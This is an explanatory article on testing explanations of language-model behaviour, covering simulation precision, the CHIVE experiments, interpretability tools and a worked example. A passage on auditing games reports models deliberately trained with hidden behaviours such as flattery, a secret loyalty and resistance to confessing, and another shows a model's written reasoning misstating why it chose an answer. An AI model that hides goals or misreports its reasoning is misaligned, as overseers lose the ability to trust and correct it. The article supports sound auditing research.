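An explanation of a model should help someone predict what the model will do on new inputs. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call this property counterfactual simulatability in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that it also answers "yes" to "Can penguins fly?". The explanation passes if the model does so, even though penguins can't fly, because the test checks only whether the reader predicted the model's answer correctly.

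In their experiments, a reader sees a question with the model's answer and explanation, then infers the model's answers to several related questions. If the explanation doesn't settle a question, the reader skips it. The score is

simulation precision = (settled questions on which the inferred answer is right) ÷ (settled questions)

This differs from a label's precision, which concerns a unit's activity. A second score, generality, is one minus the average similarity between the questions an explanation settles, so it is low when those questions are nearly identical.

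GPT-4 explained that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, might be hard to find in Casablanca because most Moroccans are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. But when asked whether pork belly was hard to find in Casablanca, it answered "no". On yes-or-no questions, predictions based on explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched the models' actual answers about 80% of the time, a measure called simulation precision. People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was barely correlated with its precision (0.012). The test can detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected.

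A precision of 80% is hard to judge without a baseline, because a reader who assumed that the model would repeat its first answer might do nearly as well. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had five language models predict each answer both without and with the explanation, and measured

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

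A gain of 0.3 means the explanation removes 30% of the predictor's errors, after subtracting any new ones. The test used 7,000 pairs of cases from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease and income, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two details. Across 18 models, the gain from a model's explanation of its own answer was between 11% and 37%. Most of this gain had little to do with self-knowledge, since it fell by only 2 to 4 points when the researchers substituted an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

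### A unit's activation and the model's behaviour

Simulation, detection and fuzzing scores measure whether a label predicts *a*(*x*), a unit's activation on an input *x*. An explanation of behaviour has to predict a different quantity,

change = share of responses showing the behaviour after an edit − share showing it before

To predict from a unit's label how an edit to the input will change the model's behaviour, a reader needs to know how the edit affects the unit's activation and how the behaviour depends on the unit. For example, one Gemma 2 feature makes the model repeat "school", but its label, "the word 'primary'", describes only what activates it. An explanation can also predict behaviour well without mentioning any unit.

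### Experiments on behaviour from real conversations

Researchers often test explanations of behaviour by planting a hint in the prompt, so that they know the cause in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, instead looked for odd behaviour in real conversations and found its causes by experiment. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four stages:

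1. Sample: run the target model 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Screen: have Claude Opus 4.6 flag unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses, and write a yes-or-no question that detects it. This question stays fixed from then on.
3. Investigate: have an Opus agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and collect 30 new responses for each edit. Another model answers the fixed question for every response.
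4. Verify: have a judge score how well the experiments support the proposed cause, and keep the investigation if it scores at least 8 out of 10.

An investigation costs about $2 in fees for Opus. In one, Gemma 3 27B had explained a script containing the function

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

where "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. The call randomNum(10, 2) can therefore return any whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made it in 1 of 30.

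| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "min", to "offset" | 7% |
| Rename only "max", to "a" | 17% |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

Gemma often worked through the arithmetic correctly and then gave a range that fitted the names. The pair of names matters more than either name alone, and the surrounding script hardly matters.

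Each investigation provides up to two true and two false claims that an edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Renaming the parameters to "a" and "b" gives a true claim, and adding the comment gives a false one. The change from the request for bugs was between these thresholds, so that edit isn't used. Excluding such cases is sensible because, with 30 responses per condition, chance alone can shift the measured difference by up to about 25 points.

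### No gain from three interpretability tools

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In three other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to one tool that reads the target's activations:

- an activation oracle, which answers a question about a chosen stretch of the conversation
- an NLA, which describes the activations at up to 32 tokens per call
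- an SAE, which lists the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens, with their labels

The table gives the AUC (0.5 is guessing) for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other predictors.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
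| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and labelled SAE features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript alone, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for claims about Qwen3-8B. When Opus was allowed more or fewer tool calls or tokens, its AUC differed from its AUC with the transcript alone by between −0.012 and +0.004, and none of these differences was distinguishable from zero.

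The predictors did use the tools. When given the NLA, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

The NLA's descriptions helped Opus predict Gemma's behaviour in some cases and misled it in others. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of odd code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising it. The NLA's descriptions mentioned this trick at every token of the explanation and never mentioned the surrounding code, so Opus correctly raised its estimate that Gemma would make the same mistake if the surrounding code were removed. In another case, Gemma had filled in a missing channel name with "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA described famous streamers, of whom xQc is one, and Opus wrongly predicted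 that changing the default would make no difference.

To find out why the NLA didn't help, Karvonen and colleagues examined its descriptions for 479 true claims. The descriptions almost always covered both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 claims (0.6%), or 1.2% when the judge read the descriptions of every token. Vaguer hints of a causal link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the prediction from the transcript raised the AUC by 0.001.

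The tools did not help with a reasoning model either, and its written reasoning could also be misleading. Asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first in the list. When the agent moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

### What the result leaves open

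The tools could only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and interchange interventions, which provide better evidence about causes, because a predictor that can intervene could run something close to the experiment whose result it is supposed to predict. This exclusion makes the test fair, but the result applies only to tools that read activations.

The activations may also contain little of the answer. An activation reflects what the model computed on the prompt it received. It could represent both the wrong range and the names "max" and "min" without marking one as the cause of the other. That connection might be recoverable only from the model's weights or circuits, and some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the edit. Because nobody knows how high a perfect reader of activations would score, the result can't show whether the information is missing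 from the activations or lost when the tools put them into words.

The same kinds of tools have done better, though not consistently, in auditing games such as the one with Claude Haiku 3.5, where researchers had trained the model to misbehave. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. On the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, tools that read or change activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. The tools made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations, and slightly lowered success on models with stronger training against confessing.

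Karvonen and colleagues list SAEs among the tools that have succeeded in auditing games, but in AuditBench they gave little benefit overall, though they helped in some cases. For example, the agent found one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with SAE features and 1 of 16 without. The best tool used another language model to write many openings for the target to continue, without using the target's internals. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs.

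Part of the tools' success in these games probably comes from how researchers alter the models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuned models with their originals on the first five tokens of random web text. The average difference in activations revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. An agent with access to these traces identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the model, and specific details over 30 times as well. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces.

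A planted secret therefore stands out in the activations but is absent from the conversation. This is the case where Denamganaï expects a reader of activations to be able to beat a reader of the transcript. In CHIVE, the cause is usually a detail of the prompt, which both readers can see. A bad habit that a model picked up in ordinary training may resemble neither case, so an auditor can't assume that either result applies to it.

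Supporters of NLAs can also reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, whereas CHIVE tests whether they help to judge a hypothesis that someone else has supplied. Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviours for which an NLA had suggested a cause, and gave two older Claude models a description of the behaviour alone. In every case, each model named the cause in its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. When asked why Claude Opus 4.6 had answered some English questions in Russian, Opus 4.1 guessed the faulty training data first in 9 of 10 attempts. But the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have influenced what they mentioned.

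The researchers started with 4,433 claims about Gemma. They removed those with a vague mechanism, evened out the numbers of true and false claims, and then removed those whose results did not reproduce or whose edits changed several things at once. The tools gave no benefit on the full set either, so these filters don't explain the result.

The selection at earlier stages is harder to undo. Each behaviour had to be frequent, seem odd to Opus, and have a cause that Opus could isolate by editing the prompt. But developers most need interpretability tools for causes that no simple edit isolates, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. CHIVE provides only indirect evidence in those cases.

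### Training models to predict their own changes

Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments as training data. They showed Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B their own responses and trained them to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Each was trained on about 37,000 to 40,000 claims about itself. Training made both models much more accurate on new investigations, and their AUC came within 0.03 of that of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

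The training also generalised to planted hints, which it had not included. In one test, the user stated an opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, and the model was asked whether its verdict would have been different without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered "yes". Afterwards it answered "yes" in 82% of the cases in which the opinion had changed its verdict and in 9% of the others. The larger model answered "yes" in only 11% of the cases in which the opinion had changed its verdict and in none of the others.

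This improvement doesn't show that the models can inspect themselves. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The reverse was also true. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* did find an advantage for self-explanation with the same two models, in a test with planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that models need more data to develop it on a wider range of behaviour.

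Explanations from models trained to write them helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues may have had better results because their models classified people from a short list of facts, which makes it easier to state a criterion that applies to the next case. Since the effect differed between weak and strong predictors, a gain measured with one predictor may not hold for another.

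### A procedure for testing an explanation

An evaluator could combine the checks from these and other studies as follows:

1. Fix the claim in advance. Write down which inputs fit it, what counts as active, what should happen to the model's behaviour, and what result would count as a failure.
2. Collect inputs that fit the label, and near misses that resemble them but don't fit.
3. Run the model on ordinary text without selecting passages, so that rare concepts stay rare.
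4. Repeat the second step in a different domain, such as letters instead of chats.
5. Compare the explanation with three controls: an explanation that belongs to something else, a simple rule that ignores the explanation, and a predictor that sees only the transcript.
6. Intervene on the unit, and make a change of similar size to a random unit for comparison.
7. Report the uncertainty of each result, and the coverage, meaning how much of the unit's activity or the model's behaviour the explanation addresses.

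The first control works best when the borrowed explanation is a close relative of the real one. Lek and colleagues use pairs of texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge model has to answer who lent the book, and the researchers compute

separation = log(*p* with the text's own explanation ÷ *p* with the other text's explanation)

where *p* is the probability that the judge gives to the right answer. An explanation that mentions only the lending of a book gets a separation of 0. Early in the training of their NLAs, the average separation rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 to between 1.2 and 2.4. At 1.2, the right explanation makes the right answer about 3.3 times as probable. Borrowing an explanation from an unrelated text would be an easier test, since the topic alone could give the answer away.

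The second control is necessary because of shortcuts like the marked tokens in fuzzing. The evaluator should choose the rule using data separate from the test data, since the best of a hundred rules will look good on any small test by luck. If the predictors are human, one group should predict with the explanation and another without it, to avoid the practice effect that was possible in Hong and Roth's study.

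It also helps to estimate the best possible score, because a model that gives different answers to the same question can't be predicted perfectly. Mayne and colleagues calculated that someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would achieve a gain of 77.8%. The gain from the explanations was 35.6%, a little under half of that maximum.

### The procedure applied to an invented label

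In this invented example, an explainer has labelled a unit in a shop's chat assistant "requests for a refund", and a developer believes that the unit makes the assistant apologise. Before the test, the evaluator sets three requirements. The label must be right at least 80% of the time on each set of selected passages, at least half of the unit's activity in ordinary text must fit the label, and setting the unit to zero must lower the rate of apologies by at least 30 percentage points.

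The 20 near misses are complaints, requests for an exchange, and questions about tax refunds. The unit is active on 18 of 20 refund requests, none of 20 random passages, and 12 of the near misses.

| Test of the label | Calculation | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund requests in chats | 18 ÷ 20 | 90% | Pass |
| The same, with 20 random passages | (18 + 20) ÷ 40 | 95% | Pass |
| The same, with 20 near misses instead | (18 + 8) ÷ 40 | 65% | Fail |
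| Refund requests in formal letters | 8 ÷ 20 | 40% | Fail |
| Share of activity in ordinary text that fits the label | 9 ÷ 39 | 23% | Fail |

An evaluator who stopped after the second row would report 95% accuracy. The near misses reduce it to 65% because the unit is also active on many messages from unhappy customers who don't want a refund. The samples are small, but the drop from chats to letters is too large to be chance, with 95% intervals of 70% to 97% for chats and 22% to 61% for letters.

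The last row comes from 10,000 passages of ordinary text. Ten are refund requests, and the unit is active on nine of them and on 30 other passages. The label correctly predicts the unit's activity on 9,969 passages, or 99.69%, but a prediction that the unit is never active would be correct on 9,961. Recall is more informative here, since the label covers only nine of the 39 passages where the unit is active, less than a quarter.

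For the first two controls, the evaluator returns to the 20 refund requests and 20 near misses. The unit is active on 30 of these passages and inactive on 10, so the evaluator uses balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups:

- The real label: ½ × (18/30 + 8/10) = 0.70
- A label from another unit, "soup recipes", which fits none of the passages: ½ × (0/30 + 10/10) = 0.50
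- A rule chosen on other data, "the passage mentions a sum of money": ½ × (24/30 + 8/10) = 0.80

The label contains information about the unit, since it predicts the unit's behaviour better than the borrowed label does. But the rule predicts it better still, so the unit may respond to disputes about money rather than to refund requests.

The third control concerns behaviour. The evaluator prepares 40 claims that an edit to a prompt would change how often the assistant apologises, half of them true. A predictor that sees only the transcript gets 30 right, and one that also has the label gets 31, so

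gain = (0.775 − 0.75) ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 0.10

This gain is not evidence for the label. The label corrected three predictions and made two wrong, and if each change were equally likely to help or hurt, at least three of the five would help half the time. A predictor given the borrowed label also gets 31 right. The real label is relevant to only 16 of the 40 claims, so its coverage of this behaviour is 40%.

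For the intervention, the evaluator collects 30 responses to one refund request under each of four conditions.

| Condition | Responses with an apology |
|---|---|
| No change | 24 of 30 |
| Refund request removed from the prompt | 3 of 30 |
| Unit set to zero | 22 of 30 |
| A random unit set to zero | 23 of 30 |

Removing the request lowers the rate of apologies by 70 points, so the request does cause most of them. Setting the unit to zero lowers it by only about 7 points, with a 95% margin of

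1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 30 + 0.73 × 0.27 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.21

or 21 points either way. The true effect could be zero, but a fall of 30 points is just outside the interval, so the developer's claim fails on this prompt. Other units may have compensated for the missing one, and the evaluator would need more prompts and a test that amplifies the unit before concluding that it has no role in apologies.

The evaluator could narrow the label to "most refund requests in shop chats, and many other complaints" and publish the failed tests with it. "Disputes about a sum of money" might be a better label, but the evaluator drew it from these 40 passages, so it needs a test on new passages.
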